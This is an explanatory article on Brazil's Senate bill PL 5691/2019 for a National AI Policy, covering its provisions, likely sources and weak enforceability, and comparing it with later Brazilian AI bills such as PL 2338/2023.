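# Brazil's Senate Bill PL 5691/2019 for a National Artificial Intelligence Policy

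## What was PL 5691/2019, and why was it proposed?

PL 5691/2019 was a bill in Brazil's Federal Senate to create a National Artificial Intelligence Policy (*Política Nacional de Inteligência Artificial*). PL stands for *projeto de lei*, an ordinary bill. Styvenson Valentim, a senator for Rio Grande do Norte who then belonged to the Podemos party, proposed it in October 2019. It never became law. The official log of its progress, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 5691, de 2019* (2019), ends on 10 December 2024, when the Senate approved a newer AI bill, PL 2338/2023, and archived Valentim's without a separate vote.

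The bill had seven articles, and its one stated aim was to encourage an environment favourable to the development of AI technologies. A "policy" here is a statute that sets principles and guidelines for public action. Guidelines (*diretrizes*) usually come without deadlines or penalties, so such a law sets a direction for ministries and agencies and lets them choose most of the means. When Valentim filed the bill, the federal government had not yet issued a national AI strategy. The science ministry issued one, the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA), by ministerial order in April 2021.

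### The case Valentim made

Valentim's written justification is six short paragraphs long. He describes AI as a new technological frontier that could create new sources of growth. He cites forecasts by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035, and that it could raise productivity by up to 40% while letting people make better use of their time. He adds that several nations, which he doesn't name, already have AI strategies that bring together government, industry and universities. He concludes that Brazil has to adopt a national policy specifically for AI because the technology is strategically important. He doesn't mention the risks of AI, although the bill's articles include safeguards. The Senate later put the justification in the same set of committee papers as *PL 21/2020* (2020), an AI bill from the lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados.

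Valentim gave no title or date for the Accenture research, but his figures match a study that the company released on 28 September 2016, Purdy and Daugherty's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*. The accompanying press release, Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016), has the same three elements as Valentim's paragraph: the doubling, the 40% and the more efficient use of time. He left out a qualification in its full headline, which limits the doubling to "12 Developed Economies". The 12, which did not include Brazil, were Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

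### What Accenture measured

For each country in the study, Purdy and Daugherty modelled two scenarios for 2035, a baseline with the growth economists then expected and one in which the economy had fully absorbed AI. They measured growth in gross value added, which is close to GDP.

Economists normally explain growth by increases in capital, increases in labour, and a remainder called total factor productivity, which captures how well an economy uses the other two. New technology is usually counted in the remainder. Purdy and Daugherty instead treated AI as a separate factor of production, a hybrid of capital and labour that can carry out tasks itself. They adapted a growth model by the economist Robin Hanson and used Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's estimates of how many work tasks machines could perform. They assumed that economies would reach half of that technical potential in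 the period and that long-run employment would stay constant. They then adjusted each country's result for its readiness to absorb new technology, with the United States as the benchmark.

Most of the forecast growth comes from treating AI as a separate factor of production. If AI worked only through total factor productivity, as earlier technologies did, it would add $897 billion, or less than 4%, to a US economy of $23.8 trillion in 2035. Counting AI as a new factor adds a further $7.4 trillion. A reader who doubts that AI differs in kind from electricity or computing therefore has little reason to accept the doubling.

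The 40% figure refers to labour productivity and compares its level in 2035 with AI to its level in the same year without AI. The results for the 12 countries range from 11% to 37%, so "up to 40" is the highest result, rounded up.

Accenture did have figures for Brazil well before Valentim filed his bill. In April 2017 it published a separate study of the region, Ovanessoff and Plastino's *How artificial intelligence can drive South America's growth* (2017). The same two researchers gave results for five South American economies in a journal article the following year, Ovanessoff and Plastino (2018), in *Planet Algorithm*. They projected that AI would raise Brazil's growth in 2035 from 3.2% to 4.1% and make its economy $432 billion, or about an eighth, larger that year than it would be without AI. The table compares Brazil and Argentina with some of the countries in the 2016 study.

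| Country | Growth in 2035 without AI | Growth in 2035 with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.8% | 2.7% | 3.4 |
| Germany | 1.4% | 3.0% | 2.1 |
| United States | 2.6% | 4.6% | 1.8 |
| United Kingdom | 2.5% | 3.9% | 1.6 |
| Brazil | 3.2% | 4.1% | 1.3 |
| Argentina | 3.0% | 3.6% | 1.2 |

Brazil falls short of a doubling because it starts from a higher baseline and gains only 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for Germany and 2.0 for the United States. An extra 0.9 points would still matter a great deal to a country with Brazil's recent growth record, but it is much less than the doubling that Valentim presented in the justification as a general property of the technology.

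A projection that AI will raise growth also does not show that a policy statute would help produce that growth. Valentim could have found better support in the same research. Purdy and Daugherty tied the gains to what they called national absorptive capacity, which includes communications infrastructure, a reliable regulatory framework, and public and private investment in the digital economy. Frontier Economics, which helped with the modelling, similarly wrote in *The scope and potential economic impact of artificial intelligence* that the doubling applied to countries that adopt AI and depended on their investing in it. This is an argument for some kind of government action, though more for money and infrastructure than for a list of principles.

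Valentim's claim about other countries was better supported. *Planet Algorithm*, an issue of an Inter-American Development Bank journal, reported that more than 13 countries had made progress on AI plans by July 2018. Its map included China, Canada, France, India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico. "Made progress on" is weaker than the justification's "already implemented", and the plans varied. Spain, for instance, had convened a council of experts to draft a white paper. Still, Valentim could fairly say in 2019 that other countries had started and that Brazil's government had not yet produced a strategy.

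### Why one senator had two AI bills

PL 5691 was Valentim's second AI bill in less than six weeks. The first, PL 5051/2019, proposed principles for the use of AI in Brazil and was justified by a different concern. In *Bill of Law No. 5051 of 2019*, Valentim (2019) acknowledged that AI could bring large gains in productivity and quality, but warned against adopting it "without minimum regulation". He wanted humans to supervise AI systems and clear rules on who pays for the damage they cause.

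Judging from the two texts, the earlier bill, PL 5051, was about the conditions under which people may use AI, and PL 5691 was about how the state should encourage its development. In his justification for PL 5691, Valentim did not mention PL 5051 or say why he filed a new bill instead of extending the old one.

The two bills were never cleanly divided, since PL 5051 also contained guidelines for government and PL 5691 also contained requirements for AI systems. In *Inteligência Artificial e Regulação*, a law article on PL 5051, Peixoto and Coutinho observed that the two bills have similar content that coincides in places. The law firm BMA likewise describes their principles and guidelines as similar. Rogério Carvalho of the Workers' Party, the senator who first handled PL 5691 in committee, treated the bills as a pair from the start and asked for a single public hearing to inform work on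 both.

According to the Senado Federal, the text of PL 5691 is dated 24 October 2019, and the Senate read it into the record the next day. Peixoto and Coutinho give 16 September 2019 for both PL 5691 and PL 5051, but that date belongs only to PL 5051. BMA also places PL 5051 in September and PL 5691 in October. Congress numbers bills in sequence, so the gap of 640 between the two is further evidence that they have different dates.

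### How a bill moves through the Senate

An ordinary bill in Brazil needs the approval of both chambers of Congress, the Federal Senate and the Chamber of Deputies. The chamber that first receives a bill debates and votes on it, then sends it to the other for review. If the second chamber amends the text, the first considers the changes. The President then signs the bill or vetoes all or part of it. PL 5691 never left the Senate, but other AI bills have moved between the chambers. The Chamber sent PL 21/2020 to the Senate in September 2021, and the Senate sent PL 2338/2023 to the Chamber after a vote in December 2024, as reported in Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

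Committees do most of the work within a chamber. Each committee gives the bill to a rapporteur (*relator*), a member who studies it, writes a report and recommends how to vote. On 25 October 2019 the Senate sent PL 5691 first to its science and technology committee (CCT) and then to its committee on constitution and justice (CCJ). Senators had five working days, from 30 October to 5 November, to propose amendments in the CCT, but none did. A month later the CCT chose Carvalho as rapporteur.

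The Senate gave the CCJ the power of terminative decision over the bill, which means the committee's vote stands as the Senate's decision, without a plenary vote, unless at least a tenth of the senators appeal. This route is common for bills that nobody expects to be controversial. Without an appeal, PL 5691 needed only two favourable committee votes to reach the Chamber of Deputies.

Three other procedures together closed that route. The first is joint processing (*tramitação conjunta*), in which the Senate handles several bills on related subjects as one file, with one report and one vote. The Senate can order it at any senator's request, and the bills can then advance only together. The second is the substitute (*substitutivo*), an amendment that replaces the entire text of one bill, which a rapporteur can offer to combine or rewrite the bills in the file. Third, once the plenary approves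 the substitute, the remaining bills lapse, and the Senate archives each one as *prejudicada*, or made moot by another decision. Lapsing is different from rejection because senators have not voted on the bill. The Senate placed PL 5691 in a joint file in August 2023, and the bill lapsed 16 months later.

### What a senator's bill could not do

Article 61 of the 1988 Constitution also limited what Valentim could propose. It reserves certain subjects for bills that the President sends to Congress, including the creation of ministries and other bodies of the federal administration. A senator may propose a national AI policy, but if the bill creates a new federal agency, it has what Brazilian lawyers call a *vício de iniciativa*, or defect of initiative. Courts can strike down a law on that ground even if both chambers approved it.

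The problem is common enough that senators were discussing a workaround the year Valentim filed his bill. Informe Manaus reported on a proposed change to Senate rules that would let a bill with this defect continue as an *indicação*, a formal suggestion that another branch of government take up the idea.

PL 5691 avoided the difficulty by naming no ministry or agency to run the policy and setting up no council. Carvalho approved of this in his April 2022 report to the CCT, writing that the bill had been drafted to avoid changing the organisation or duties of the executive bodies that would carry out the policy. He recommended approval, with some additions to the bill's principles. But the omission also meant that nobody in government would have had a specific duty to put the policy into effect.

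In 2025, the President proposed a bill that did create such bodies. Its text, which appears in *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025) from the Brazilian bar institute (IAB), sets up a national system for the development, regulation and governance of AI. A Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence would head the system and formulate, coordinate and supervise national policy. If a senator had proposed the same provision, it could have been challenged on that ground.

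## What would the bill have established?

Valentim's bill consists mostly of lists: four principles, eleven guidelines, nine requirements for AI systems and three instruments. It would not have set up an agency or council, and it contains no definitions. The text takes up less than three pages of the committee papers it shares with the Câmara dos Deputados bill.

### Aim, principles and guidelines

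Article 1 would have created the National AI Policy to encourage AI development. Article 2 has the principles:

- inclusive and sustainable development
- respect for ethics, human rights, democratic values and diversity
- protection of privacy and personal data
- transparency, security and reliability

Principles like these guide officials designing programmes and judges interpreting the rest of a law, but they don't require anyone to do a particular thing.

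Article 3 comes closer to a programme of government. The table groups its eleven guidelines by subject.

| Subject | Guidelines in Article 3 |
|---|---|
| Ethics and growth | Set ethical standards for the use of AI (I); promote inclusive and sustainable growth (II) |
| Public services | Improve the quality and efficiency of services to the population (III) |
| Research, cooperation and tax | Encourage public and private investment in AI research and development (IV); promote cooperation among public bodies and companies (V); increase exchange between experts and institutions in Brazil and abroad (VI); support research at science and technology institutions (VII); foster innovation and digital entrepreneurship, with tax incentives for companies that invest in research (VIII) |
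| Training | Train technology professionals in AI (IX) |
| Workers | Value human work (X); promote a just digital transition that reduces AI's harm to the labour market and labour relations (XI) |

Five of the eleven concern research and business, which fits the bill's aim. The tax incentive is the most concrete, but Valentim did not specify a tax, rate or amount. Article 150 of the Constitution allows such tax relief only through a specific law, so Congress would have had to pass another law before any company paid less tax.

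The guidelines on workers are even looser. In labour and climate policy, "just transition" means that people who lose their work to a large economic change should get help with its costs. Valentim proposed no fund, benefit or retraining scheme to provide that help. His training guideline covers technology professionals but not workers in other fields whose jobs AI might change.

### Money, agreements and entry into force

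Article 5 lists the policy's three instruments. One is a set of cross-cutting programmes run jointly by public bodies and private institutions. Another is Brazil's existing sectoral funds, which pay for research largely from levies on particular industries, such as oil. The third is the *convênio*, an agreement in which the parties pool resources for a shared purpose. Under the bill, these agreements would have been used to develop "social technologies", a Brazilian term for cheap, repeatable solutions that communities help to design for social problems.

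Article 6 would have let the federal government and other public entities sign agreements (*convênios*) with public or private partners, Brazilian or foreign, to obtain expertise, staff or money for the policy. It would not have required them to do so, and public bodies could already sign such agreements under general law. Neither article would have committed any money.

Article 7 would have put the law into effect on the day of its publication, so AI products already on the market would have had to meet the nine requirements in Article 4 from that day. The immediate start would hardly have mattered for the guidelines, which officials could have followed at their own pace.

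### Article 4 and its possible models

Article 4 sets nine requirements that the technology itself "must" (*devem*) meet. Six closely match the headline principles of *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an ethical charter that Marc-Antoine Dilhac, Christophe Abrassart, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote after workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts and interested parties.

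| PL 5691, Article 4: AI solutions must | Montréal Declaration |
|---|---|
| I. respect people's autonomy | "respect for the autonomy of individuals" |
| II. preserve people's intimacy and privacy | "Privacy and intimacy must be protected" |
| III. preserve the bonds of solidarity among peoples and generations | "maintaining the bonds of solidarity among people and generations" |
| IV. be intelligible, justifiable and accessible | "intelligibility, justifiability, and accessibility criteria" |
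| V. be open to democratic scrutiny and allow debate and control by the population | "subjected to democratic scrutiny, debate, and control" |
| VI. be compatible with social and cultural diversity and not restrict personal choices of lifestyle | "maintaining social and cultural diversity", with no restriction on "the scope of lifestyle choices" |

The order matches too. Valentim's six items follow the sequence of the Declaration from autonomy to diversity and skip only its principle of equity.

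The remaining requirements are that AI solutions contain safety tools that allow human intervention whenever necessary (VII), provide traceable decisions without discriminatory or prejudiced bias (VIII), and follow governance standards for continuous risk management (IX). These are closer to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which recommends that the people and organisations that run AI systems ensure traceability and manage risks continuously. Brazil was one of six non-member countries that signed up to it in May 2019, five months before Valentim filed his bill, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

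Article 2 closely resembles the OECD's principles on AI. The first four of the OECD's five principles cover nearly everything in Valentim's list: inclusive growth and sustainable development; human rights, democratic values, privacy and diversity; transparency; and robustness, security and safety. The bill omits the fifth, accountability. Article 3 also resembles the OECD's request that governments ensure a "fair transition for workers".

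Item VII may draw on a Portuguese summary of the OECD principles. Its wording is almost the same as that of the science ministry's summary in the EBIA, which describes safeguards that allow human intervention "sempre que necessário" (whenever necessary) (MCTI, 2021). The ministry published its text after Valentim filed the bill, so he can't have copied it, but both could draw on an earlier summary.

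These are only resemblances, and no source shows that Valentim or his staff worked from either document. His justification mentions neither. Vieira Filho's survey of 15 AI bills in *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2023) recorded no reference to any international instrument in PL 5691. The nearest thing to evidence is a later bill by another senator, Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, who reused most of Article 4. His justification, in Senado Federal's *Bill of Law 872/2021* (2021), names both the Montréal Declaration and the OECD. This shows where he thought the ideas came from and makes it more likely that Valentim's text had the same origins.

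### Could anyone have enforced Article 4?

Article 4 would have been more than advice, because a statute that uses the word "must" can bind private companies. But Valentim attached no authority, deadline, individual remedy or penalty to it. The article places the duty on "AI solutions", and software can't owe a legal duty, so a court would have had to decide whether the duty fell on the developer, the seller or the organisation using the product. The court might also have had to decide whether Article 4 covered all AI in Brazil or only AI that the policy supported, because Article 1 describes the whole law as a policy to encourage development.

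Suppose that a woman in Natal applies for a loan through her bank's app. The bank's scoring software turns her down within seconds, and the bank gives no reason. She suspects that the software marked her down for her neighbourhood, which can stand in for race and income. If PL 5691 were law, she could make three arguments from Article 4:

- The system must be intelligible and justifiable, so the bank should be able to explain the refusal.
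- The decision must be traceable and free of discriminatory bias, so the bank should be able to show which data counted against her.
- The system must allow human intervention whenever necessary, so a member of staff should look at her case.

The bank could answer each point. It could say that its software is an ordinary statistical scorecard and not AI, a term the bill does not define. It could say that the company that built the software is responsible for its design. It could also argue that the bank's own analysts can understand the system, which is all the text requires, and that nobody had found human intervention "necessary" in a routine loan application.

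The documents the bill resembles address several of these points. The Montréal Declaration's detailed provisions say that people subject to a decision affecting their quality of life should get a justification in language they understand. They should also know whether an AI system made the decision, and a human should make the final decision where time and circumstances permit. The OECD says people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors behind it. Valentim's bill states the general principles without this detail, so it describes the qualities of a good system but gives the applicant no express rights.

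The loan applicant would have had no AI regulator to complain to and would have had to sue in the ordinary courts. A judge could have used Article 4 as a standard for how a careful lender behaves, and awarded damages or ordered disclosure under general civil and consumer law. The bill would not have allowed her to obtain a fine against the bank or entitled her to the loan.

She would have had a stronger case under the General Data Protection Law (LGPD), which Congress passed in August 2018 and whose main provisions took effect in September 2020. Article 20 lets people request a review of decisions that a company makes solely by automated processing of their personal data, expressly including decisions about credit. The company must give clear information about its criteria. If it withholds information to protect trade secrets, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination.

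PL 5691 could still have helped her in limited ways. If a judge accepted that Article 4 bound the bank, the bank could not have defended itself by saying that it kept no record of how the software reached its result. The requirement on human intervention in item VII could also have mattered, because in July 2019 the President vetoed a provision that would have required a human to carry out reviews under the LGPD. A court might have read item VII as restoring that protection in some cases, although the phrase "whenever necessary" would have given it ample grounds to refuse.

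### Carvalho's report and amendment

Carvalho recommended approval to the CCT in April 2022, when the EBIA had been in place for a year. His report said that AI would have immeasurable effects on health, education, transport and industry, and would reshape the labour market. He found the bill compatible with the EBIA and praised its restraint regarding executive bodies. He also credited it with rules that would govern the future of the digital environment, which greatly overstates what the text could have done.

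Carvalho proposed one amendment, which made three changes to Article 2. The privacy principle would have required compliance with the LGPD. The principle on transparency, security and reliability would also have guaranteed accountability for the processes behind automated decisions. A new fifth principle would have protected copyright and intellectual property, because developers generally have to copy and edit the data they use to train AI models. Carvalho raised the copyright issue seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the use of copyrighted training data was much less widely disputed.

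The addition on accountability would have given Article 2 the item it lacked from the OECD's list. It would have done less for the loan applicant in Natal, because Carvalho left Article 4 unchanged and didn't say who would have to account for a decision, or to whom. The reference to the LGPD wouldn't have created a new duty either, since companies already had to obey that law. According to the Senado Federal record, Carvalho's first term as rapporteur ended with the legislature in December 2022, and the CCT never voted on his proposal.

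### What scholars criticised

Almeida, Zaganelli and Gonçalves (2020) made the most direct academic criticism of the bill in *Inteligência artificial*. They objected that neither of Valentim's bills defines AI, and argued that a law has to be exact about what it regulates. This objection holds for rules such as Article 4, because a bank that has to comply needs to know whether its scorecard counts as AI. Valentim could have adopted the definition that the OECD had published in May 2019. A definition matters less for the parts of the bill that promote AI. Peixoto and Coutinho, who made the same objection to PL 5051, acknowledged that AI has no universal definition and that this gives researchers a broader and more flexible view of the field. A policy that funds research can use a vague term, and may even benefit from one as the technology changes.

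Almeida and colleagues thought the guidelines were positive but the means of carrying them out imprecise. They pointed to Article 5, which lists programmes and funds without detailing the investment or what the programmes should focus on. Their criticism is weaker on investment, because the constitutional rule on presidential initiative kept Valentim from creating or reorganising federal bodies, and Congress sets spending through the annual budget. It holds for the programmes' focus, because he could still have chosen priorities, such as AI for public hospitals or for Portuguese-language research.

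Writing about PL 5051, Peixoto and Coutinho asked whether Brazil needed a bill to establish that AI must respect dignity, freedom, democracy and equality, when the Constitution already protects them. They added that judges can use constitutional principles and the flexible law of civil liability to deal with new technologies, without a special statute for each one. Their question also applies to Article 2 of PL 5691. The best argument for a bill is that the more technical items of Article 4 cover traceable decisions and tools for human intervention, which the Constitution does not mention. A judge deriving such duties from general principles might take years, and different courts might reach different results.

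PL 5691 contains no penalties. The closest criticism comes from the Brazilian university and think tank Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV, 2022), whose comments on another bill, PL 21/2020, called for penalties for breaches of that bill's guidelines and gave the European Commission's proposed AI regulation as a model. Adding fines to Valentim's text without first rewriting the duties would have been a mistake. It would be unfair to punish a company for failing to "preserve the bonds of solidarity among peoples", because nobody could tell in advance what that requires.

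Vieira Filho reviewed what the AI bills offered workers and found that some lacked depth on Brazilian conditions. He suggested that legislators could have used more national data or named occupations that AI affects, such as doing small paid tasks through online platforms. Both of Valentim's worker guidelines are open to this objection, and data were available. A 2019 study by the UN's economic commission for Latin America, which MCTI later cited in the EBIA, estimated that 12% of jobs in Brazil were at high risk of automation within five years. A supporter could still reply that guidelines only set a direction and that ministries can supply the detail.

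### What the government did without a statute

The science ministry began work on the EBIA in 2019 by hiring specialist consultants through a cooperation project with UNESCO. It then compared national and foreign experience and opened a public consultation on 12 December 2019, seven weeks after Valentim filed PL 5691. The consultation closed on 3 March 2020 with about 1,000 contributions.

The resulting strategy covers many of the same topics as Article 3. MCTI's six objectives were to help develop ethical principles, sustain investment in research, remove barriers to innovation, train professionals, encourage Brazilian AI internationally, and promote cooperation between government, industry and research centres. MCTI organised the work under nine headings, including regulation, governance, education, the workforce, public services and public security. It also adopted the OECD's definition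 of an AI system, which the bill lacked.

The ministry was also already spending money, and counted 139 start-ups in its support programmes, 100 of them in a programme specifically for AI. It explained the problem it was trying to solve more clearly than Valentim had, reporting that Brazil spent 1.27% of its GDP on research and development, compared with an OECD average of 2.39%. Like the bill, though, the EBIA left a lot for later, setting objectives that the ministry said officials could break down into more specific actions.

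The government could promote AI without PL 5691, and had started to before the CCT had a report on the bill. But a statute would have been harder to change than a ministerial order. The minister replaced the text of the EBIA with a second order three months after the first, while only Congress can amend or repeal a law. A statute can also bind private companies. Under Article 5 of the Constitution, only a law can oblige anyone to do something, so a minister could not have imposed the requirements in Article 4 of the bill on a bank by order.

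## How did it differ from the other AI bills?

Four other general AI bills from 2019 to 2023 ended up in the same Senate file as PL 5691. Valentim's was the only one that set out a national policy, with instruments for government programmes and research funding. Its binding rules were among the weakest, because it named no one to pay for damage or enforce the law. The table compares the bills as introduced, except for PL 21/2020, which appears in the version the Chamber of Deputies sent to the Senate on 30 September 2021.

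| | PL 5691/2019 | PL 5051/2019 | PL 21/2020 | PL 872/2021 | PL 2338/2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | None | None | Systems that can learn | None | Broad, including logic-based systems |
| Duties | Nine requirements for AI solutions | Human supervision; AI only assists decisions | Mostly principles; sector bodies set duties | Seven requirements for AI solutions | Risk assessment, governance, explanations, incident reports |
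| Liability | None | The system's supervisor | Fault as the general rule; no need to prove fault in consumer cases | None | Without fault for high and excessive risk; presumed fault otherwise |
| Authority | None | None | Existing sector bodies | None | One that the executive designates |
| Penalties | None | None | None | None | Fines, suspension and others |
| Support for innovation | Investment, research funds, tax incentives | None specific | Investment, regulatory sandboxes, self-regulation | Investment, tax incentives | Regulatory sandboxes, exception for data mining |

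A regulatory sandbox is a scheme that lets companies test a product under a regulator's supervision.

### PL 5051/2019

PL 5051, Valentim's first bill, is stricter than PL 5691 about the role of people. Its Article 4 provides that AI decision-making systems "will always be auxiliary to human decision-making", while PL 5691 calls only for tools that let people intervene when necessary. Under PL 5051, a bank employee would have had to decide on the Natal applicant's loan, with the software as an aid.

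Taken literally, the rule would also cover a fraud filter that blocks a card payment faster than any employee could decide. Valentim softened it by letting the kind of supervision vary with the type, severity and implications of the decision. A court might have accepted that someone who sets and reviews the filter's rules is supervising it.

The same article makes the system's human supervisor liable for damage, and Valentim wrote in his justification that this would always be the case. This gives an injured person someone to sue, which PL 5691 does not. But it could leave a bank employee paying for the errors of software that she didn't design and can't inspect. She would also be less able to compensate the customer than the bank or the developer would be.

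Parentoni, Valentini and Alves (2020), in *Panorama da regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, saw some merit in PL 5051 but found technical and legal errors and a mismatch with how AI works in practice. They thought the original version of PL 21 was more complete and precise than either of Valentim's bills, though it also needed work.

### PL 21/2020

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck proposed PL 21, and the Chamber of Deputies rewrote it before sending it to the Senate. The Chamber's version has ten articles and restrains regulators more than any of the other bills. Under Article 6, public bodies may write specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law, and they must first hold a public consultation and analyse the likely impact. They must also keep the rules proportionate to the actual risks, and compare those risks with the system's benefits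 and with the risks of similar systems that don't use AI. For example, a regulator looking at credit software would have to ask whether it makes worse mistakes than a loan officer.

The bill leaves supervision to the bodies that already oversee each sector. They would set rights and duties, recognise self-regulatory institutions, and monitor how companies manage risk.

Rules on liability would normally require an injured person to show that someone acted negligently or deliberately. In consumer cases, however, a company would owe compensation without proof of fault, but only for its own share of the damage. The loan applicant would probably have benefited from this exception as a customer of the bank. She could also have asked for the general criteria behind the system if it posed a relevant risk to fundamental rights, although the bank could have withheld trade secrets.

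First, however, she would have had to show that the software was AI. PL 21 lists statistical methods among AI techniques but excludes automation that follows only preset parameters and can't learn. The bank could have argued that its scorecard was fixed and therefore excluded. In *Contribuições escritas*, Sarlet, Corrêa and Oliveira (2022) called this definition excessively restrictive because it would leave out IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and other programs that researchers have long called AI even though they don't learn. Valentim's bills have the opposite problem because they don't define AI.

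PL 21 also differs from PL 5691 on copyright. The bill would have allowed developers to train AI on protected works as long as this didn't affect the owner's normal use of them. Carvalho's amendment to PL 5691 would have made copyright protection a principle, with no exception for training.

### PL 872/2021

Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo's *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021* reused most of PL 5691 and added parts of PL 5051. The table follows the order of its Articles 2 to 5.

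| PL 872 | Subject | PL 5691 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, I–II | Ethics, human rights, democratic values and diversity; privacy and personal data | 2, II–III | Same wording |
| 2, III | Transparency, reliability and security | 2, IV | Same ideas, reordered |
| 2, IV | Human intervention whenever necessary | 4, VII | Becomes a foundation of the law |
| 3, I | Inclusive growth and sustainable development | 2, I; 3, II | Two items merged |
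| 3, II | Research, innovation and entrepreneurship | 3, VII–VIII | Shortened |
| 3, III | Quality and efficiency of services | 3, III | Same wording |
| 4, I | Autonomy | 4, I | Same wording |
| 4, II | Diversity and choice of lifestyle | 4, VI | Same wording |
| 4, III | Solidarity among peoples and generations | 4, III | Same wording |
| 4, IV | Democratic scrutiny | 4, V | Same wording |
| 4, V | Safety tools for human intervention | 4, VII | Omits "whenever necessary" |
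| 4, VI–VII | Traceable, unbiased decisions; risk management | 4, VIII–IX | Same wording |
| 5, I | Digital education | None | PL 5051 has a broader item on education |
| 5, II | Policies to train workers | None | Close to PL 5051 |
| 5, III | Gradual adoption of AI | None | Same as PL 5051 |
| 5, IV | Investment in research | 3, IV | Adds "in national territory" |
| 5, V | Public and private cooperation | 3, V | Adds research centres |
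| 5, VI–VII | Tax incentives; training of technology professionals | 3, VIII–IX | Same wording |

The justification also repeats Valentim's passage on the Accenture forecasts almost word for word. Vital do Rêgo didn't mention either of Valentim's bills, but the overlap is too extensive to be a coincidence. Senator Eduardo Gomes, rapporteur of the temporary commission that examined the Senate's AI bills, noticed some of the overlap. His June 2024 report, in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), describes Article 4 of PL 872 as similar in structure to Article 4 of PL 5691.

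Vital do Rêgo left out two of the nine requirements in that article. One was privacy, but this matters little because privacy still appears among his bill's foundations. The other was that AI be intelligible, justifiable and accessible, which was the loan applicant's best argument for an explanation. Under PL 872 she would have had only a general reference to transparency. He also dropped the just transition for workers, the sectoral funds and the agreements with outside partners. His short bill covered the use of AI and set guidelines for states and municipalities as well as the federal government, but it did not create a National AI Policy.

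### PL 2338/2023

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco's bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), is much longer than PL 5691/2019 and is based on a draft by a commission of jurists. Its 45 articles give rights to people affected by AI and impose duties on the providers who develop AI systems and the operators who use them.

The duties depend on a system's risk. Before putting a system on the market, a provider would have to assess that risk and record the result. The bill bans a few uses as excessively risky, including illegitimate or disproportionate universal social scoring by the state, and systems that exploit people's age or disability to make them harm themselves. It lists 14 high-risk uses, among them recruitment, school admissions, medical diagnosis and credit scoring. Providers and operators of these systems would have to test them, log their operation and assess their impact. The conclusions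 of the impact assessment would be public. They would also have to report serious incidents to the authority.

Valentim's and Pacheco's bills both call for traceable decisions, but Pacheco's also makes traceability an enforceable duty. Valentim's bill covers it in a few words in Article 4, addressed to "AI solutions". Pacheco's lists it as a principle and also requires providers and operators of high-risk systems to use automatic logging tools, so that others can check the system's accuracy and look for discrimination. If a company failed to keep the logs, the authority could fine it up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infraction, or suspend the system.

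The loan applicant would have had far stronger rights than under PL 5691. She could have requested a free explanation of the refusal, in language she understood, and the bank would have had 15 days to reply, with one possible 15-day extension. The explanation would have covered the data used in her case and the main factors behind the result. She could then have contested the decision and asked for a human review, which the bank could have refused only by proving that it was impossible.

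If the software had lowered her score because of her neighbourhood, she could have relied on the bill's definition of indirect discrimination, which covers criteria that seem neutral but put a particular group at a disadvantage without a reasonable justification. If she had suffered damage, the bank would have been liable without proof of fault, because credit scoring was on the high-risk list. She could also have taken an unresolved complaint to the authority.

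Pacheco faced the same constitutional limit as Valentim on creating federal bodies. His bill required the executive to designate an authority, so it provided for enforcement without creating an agency.

### Principles or enforceable duties?

In a 2021 note, written before Pacheco filed his bill, the research and training organisation Data Privacy Brasil argued that the original version of PL 21 had too many principles and too little binding force. It said that ethical frameworks tend to treat the harms of AI as matters of individual choice when they are systemic, and that earlier debates about the internet had exposed the weakness of this approach. It thought a statute would fail to regulate AI without supervision or a means of compelling companies to comply. The criticism applies at least as strongly to PL 5691.

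Data Privacy Brasil still recommended combining principles with strict lists of permitted and prohibited conduct, though it accepted that such lists had also proved inadequate. Some AI systems are so opaque that nobody can explain how they reached a result, and principles can guide developers until regulators know enough to write more specific duties. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a civil society coalition, put more weight on discrimination in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023). It argued that transparency and diversity have to be part of a system's design, or AI will perpetuate existing inequalities. It also saw regulation as a way to make AI useful for innovation and public administration.

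Some senators and business groups feared that the duties in Pacheco's bill would slow innovation. Senators proposed amendments to remove the initial risk assessment, give sector regulators more control over the high-risk category and delete the protections for workers. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, partly blamed lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) for a failed attempt to vote on the bill in the commission.

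Gomes accepted part of the case against heavy duties. In *Complementação de Voto*, a late 2024 supplement to his report, he widened the exemptions for testing and development and made the initial risk assessment good practice instead of an obligation. He also removed large-scale use as a criterion for high risk, because most AI systems rely on large amounts of data and the criterion could have placed a heavy regulatory burden on them. He presented the result as a move away from Europe's precautionary approach, which he said critics had found disproportionate and static. He rejected an amendment with detailed rules for public bodies, arguing that a text based more on principles would take longer to become obsolete.

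Protecting rights can hold back economic development, although Pacheco had denied any trade-off between the two. A small company that has to pay qualified professionals to assess a high-risk system has less to spend on improving it. His bill did let the authority set different conditions for small firms and start-ups.

But vague principles create problems for businesses too. A bank could not have known from Article 4 of PL 5691 which records a judge would later expect it to have kept. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, wrote that the lack of a specific legal framework was creating uncertainty for companies, and called for clear rules that promote innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights. The disagreement was therefore about how many duties to impose and on which systems. A short list of duties for the riskiest uses would have served both companies and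 the public better than Valentim's nine broad requirements for all uses.

### How much of PL 5691 reappears in the approved bill?

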